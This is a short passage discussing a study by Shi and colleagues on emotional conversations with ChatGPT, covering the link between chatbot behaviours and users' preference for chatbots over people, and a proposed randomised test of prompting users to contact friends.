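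Shi and colleagues propose that a chatbot that notices an emotional conversation could encourage the user to contact other people as well. They did not test this, and one of their results suggests that it may not be simple. Of the 13 things they examined that ChatGPT or the participants did, 12 were associated with a greater preference for a chatbot and a lower preference for a human at the end of the month, including ChatGPT pointing people to sources of support. The most likely reason is that people who shared more problems received more of these suggestions, so the result doesn't mean that the suggestions backfired. A fair test would randomly assign some users to a chatbot that asks whether they have told anyone else, and then count how many contact a friend.
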